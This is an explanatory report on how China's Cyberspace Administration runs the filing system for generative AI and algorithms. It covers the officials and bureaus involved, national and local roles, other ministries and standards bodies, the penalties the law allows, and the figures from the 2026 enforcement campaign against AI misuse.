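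The CAC also has a legal reason to call the procedure a filing. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow a ministry's own rules to create a licence, and the CAC's AI measures are rules of that rank. As of April 2026, Xie and colleagues still described the system as departmental rules and other regulatory documents that rank below the general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

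A national AI law could give the filing process a firmer basis. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines proposals for one, including the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, a draft by Chinese scholars. A statute could openly require a licence for some models and make officials accept complete paperwork for the rest. To settle the dispute, it would have to specify whether the CAC may refuse a model, on what grounds and within what time. If it only required providers to "file", as current rules do, the CAC could go on testing models and withholding filing numbers.

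## Which offices and officials run the system, and how they enforce it

The CAC issues AI rules and completes filings under its government name, 国家互联网信息办公室, which it translates as the Cyberspace Administration of China. It runs clean-up campaigns against AI products under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (中央网络安全和信息化委员会办公室). The same person is director under both names. The commission is a Communist Party body chaired by Xi Jinping. The State Council, China's cabinet, appoints the government agency's deputy directors. Having both roles probably helps the CAC, because a government agency can issue binding rules and a Party office carries more weight with other ministries and the provinces.

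### The officials at the top

Zhuang Rongwen has directed the CAC since before the registry opened and was still in post in December 2026. Zhuang signed the 2022 algorithm provisions, the deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures, and is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Having a propaganda official lead the agency that tests chatbots fits the filing rules, under which a service's duty to file depends on its power to sway opinion.

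Zhuang's *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026), in the Party journal *Qiushi*, explains how the CAC sees its remit. Zhuang writes that regulators used to govern mainly information, but now also have to govern data, algorithms, large models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Zhuang wants filing, assessment, monitoring and the handling of violations to work as one system. The article lists "technology out of control" (技术失控) as a growing risk, one that the filing standard for generative AI doesn't explicitly cover. But Zhuang's examples are more familiar: deepfakes, false information, poisoned training data and criminal use of agents.

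In August 2024, Zhuang promised to streamline large-model filing and to improve the safety standards for grading systems, testing them and responding to emergencies. The CAC has since simplified at least the paperwork. On 9 November 2026, it shut down the original algorithm registry and its blockchain registry, and opened one website for filing generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services. The new site is called the Internet New Technology and New Application Information Service Filing System (互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统), according to the CAC's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The notice announces no change to the filing duties. It also doesn't explain what happens to the old entries, so companies whose apps link to them may have to replace the links.

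Below Zhuang, the State Council appointed Zhang Yongjun a deputy director in September 2026 in place of Niu Yibing, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention Zhang's responsibilities. Other senior officials have spoken or appeared for the CAC on related subjects:

- Wang Jingtao, a deputy director, presented China's approach to regulating AI at a conference session in Quanzhou in July 2025, China Daily (2025) reported.
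- Wu Dong, the chief engineer, attended a forum on AI security in Hong Kong in April 2026, according to China Daily (2026).
- Li Changxi, a deputy director under both of the CAC's names, spoke on internet law enforcement in Tianjin on 3 December 2026.

Li's speech suggests a role in enforcement, but none of these appearances reveals which deputy director supervises filing.

### Who drafts the rules and who handles the filings

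Sheehan argues that mid-level officials, academics and company researchers did more to shape China's AI rules than its top leaders. Drafting seems to have moved between bureaus within the CAC. Sheehan infers from the addresses for public comments that the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law (网络法治局) drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, and that the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau (网络安全协调局) drafted those on generative AI. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since one bureau could collect comments on rules that another had drafted.

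The CAC does not appear to have made public which bureau handles filings from day to day or who heads it. The Network Management Technology Bureau (网络管理技术局) is a plausible candidate because of its technical remit, but the CAC's recent notices on filing don't mention it or any other bureau. The CAC provides a telephone number and office hours for companies with questions about the new website.

The Bureau of Cyber Law Enforcement and Supervision (网络执法与监督局) and the economic crime office of China's top prosecutors organised the 2026 Tianjin event on online enforcement, according to *“净网为民 共治共享”2026网络执法成效主题宣传活动在天津举行* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials from a standing mechanism that coordinates online enforcement between agencies also attended. The enforcement bureau is separate from the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law, and BNU Law School's *Build a Clean Cyberspace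 with Good Laws and Sound Governan* (2025) lists the two as joint organisers of a forum. The CAC may therefore divide drafting, filing and punishment between three bureaus, although the part about filing is a guess.

### National and local offices

Article 25 of the 2022 provisions lets both the national CAC and its provincial counterparts grant an algorithm filing. A generative AI filing needs the national CAC's approval, while local offices handle registration on their own.

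Local offices also announce the results first. Bit Wise found that provincial offices published new filings on their WeChat accounts as they came through, while the national CAC compiled them only occasionally. Beijing had completed 325 generative AI filings by 28 October 2026, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). That was about 26% of the national total, down from 30% in January. Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported that Guangdong had reached 266 by 24 November, after adding 36 in its latest batch.

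Registration falls more heavily on local offices. The Beijing Municipal Government reported that Beijing had registered 147 applications by January 2026. In November it announced another 106 at once. A local office may also face conflicting pressures, because the city government presents a high number of filings as an economic success. The national review of each new model limits how far a province could go to help its own companies, but registration has no second check.

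It is still unclear who tests the models. Lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise disagreed about the role of provincial offices, and some said the CAC had outsourced tests to other organisations, which Bit Wise could not identify. If they are right, a company may not know who judged its model, or whether the tester also works for a competitor.

### Other ministries

The CAC wrote the first draft of the algorithm provisions alone, and three other agencies joined it for the final version. Article 3 gives the CAC "overall coordination" and leaves the telecommunications authority (the industry ministry), the police and the market regulator to supervise algorithms within their existing duties. The final version also adds a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour, which probably reflects the market regulator's role (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic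 Recommendation Management Provisions*).

The agencies involved vary by subject. The CAC, the telecommunications authority and the police supervise deep synthesis under provisions that the market regulator did not sign. Seven bodies issued the generative AI measures: the CAC, the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security.

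These agencies seem to have little to do with filing itself. In the summer of 2023, before the final generative AI measures took effect, officials relied on an older security assessment for "new technologies and new applications" that also involved the police. Bit Wise concluded that this had been a temporary arrangement and that the CAC was now the only agency responsible for enforcing the generative AI rules. The CAC's own notices, however, describe filing as work it does "together with relevant departments", and the algorithm provisions also let the other agencies punish violations. A company therefore apparently applies to the CAC alone, but could still hear from the police or the market regulator about what its algorithm does.

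### Standards bodies, advisers and testers

The CAC leaves much of the technical detail to a standards committee, TC260. When the CAC and three other agencies issued rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, TC260 and the market regulator finalised a mandatory standard on how to apply the labels, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The security standard for generative AI also supplies technical detail but isn't mandatory.

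The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, assesses AI systems and convenes an industry alliance. Its obvious expertise in testing models doesn't show that it is one of the outside testers the lawyers mentioned.

The Beijing Algorithm Registration Center (北京算法登记服务中心) helps companies prepare their large-model filing papers, but the CAC decides on them. Local government founded the centre with Huawei and a state-backed developer, Zhongguancun Development Group, and it opened in Beijing's Mentougou district in July 2024. Most of the services described in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation* are commercial, although the paper presents the opening as a significant step in regulating AI. The commercial services are registering intellectual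 property in algorithms and data, arranging trades, and offering computing power and legal advice. The centre's first clients included the AI companies Baichuan and iFlytek.

Regulators and industry work closely together, as Huawei's role shows. The company helped to draft the security standard and to found the centre. It has also filed a generative AI service of its own, and it checks other companies' filings in its app store.

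### What the law allows regulators to do

Under Article 31 of the 2022 provisions, regulators first issue a warning or an official notice of criticism to a company that fails to file an algorithm or display its filing number, and set a deadline to correct the violation. If the company refuses, or if the case is serious, they must suspend its "information updates" and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The article applies only where no higher-ranking law already sets a penalty.

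The maximum fine would be negligible for Tencent or ByteDance. Suspending updates could hurt them much more, because a news or video app that can't publish anything new soon loses its audience. The effect on a chatbot is less clear, since its answers are not "updates" in the same sense.

Under Article 33, if a company obtained a filing by hiding facts or submitting false materials, the authorities cancel the filing and issue a warning or criticism. In serious cases, they also order a suspension and impose the same range of fines. They also cancel the filings of companies that close a service without reporting it, or that receive a heavy penalty such as an order to close a website. Companies therefore have some reason to answer the self-assessment truthfully, because they can lose their filing over a false answer. But someone has to discover that the answer is false, and users and competitors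 can't help with that because the assessments aren't public.

Penalties may become heavier. In the article, Zhuang calls for revising the State Council's rules on internet information services, which are part of the legal basis for the algorithm provisions and rank above them.

### Penalties in practice

Published reports of penalties for missing filings give little detail. In September 2026 the CAC announced a set of enforcement cases that included new technologies put online without an assessment. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) gives no company names or fines for the cases involving these technologies. Failing to carry out an assessment is also a different offence from failing to file, although a public chatbot needs both an assessment and a filing.

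Shanghai's cyberspace office gave more figures in June 2025, after ordering platforms including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD to remove AI products and content that broke the rules. Unregistered AI services were one of its six targets. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that about 2,700 AI agents and more than 820,000 posts were removed. The other targets included unauthorised copies of faces or voices and tools that undress people in photographs, so the figures don't show how many agents were removed for being unregistered.

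Many problems probably never lead to a formal penalty. Bit Wise gives a secondhand report that the CAC stays in contact with AI providers after launch, much as it does with other online platforms. Guangdong's office conducts technical patrols, makes site visits and summons companies for talks (约谈), a standard way for Chinese regulators to press for changes.

### The 2026 campaign

On 30 April 2026 the CAC launched a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, which would also check whether large models had complied with registration requirements, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The CAC's July report on the first phase, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), lists failure to file or register large models first among the campaign's targets, ahead of weak moderation, data poisoning and missing labels.

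The CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products (websites, apps and agents). It did not say how many of them lacked a filing or registration. The campaign was much larger than the one a year earlier. *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025) describes the first phase of that earlier campaign. The only figures given here for the second phase of the 2026 campaign come from an automatically written summary in the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

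| Phase | AI products | Items of content | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 2025 | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 |
| First phase, 2026 | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
| Second phase, 2026 | 2,400 (apps only) | over 5.6 million | 49,000 |

Most of the 14,000 products were probably small agents that users had built on larger platforms, so the figure isn't a count of unfiled chatbots. The campaign dealt with almost nine times as many products as the 1,586 generative AI services that had been filed or registered in China by the end of June 2026. In 2025, Shanghai's 2,700 agents alone would have made up about three-quarters of the national count of products, if the CAC counted them all. Such an agent may break the rules because of what it does, even when the model behind it has a filing number.

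The second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and paid networks of fake commenters. Filing was not among the new priorities, but some of the checks introduced in the first phase could outlast the campaign. Beijing's office combined platforms' own inspections with regular patrols, technical screening and follow-up of tips, and removed a batch of AI apps. Huawei added a specific check of generative AI filings and content labels to its app store. Such a check can stop an unfiled app from reaching phone users without officials having to find it, but it doesn't cover chatbots that run on websites.
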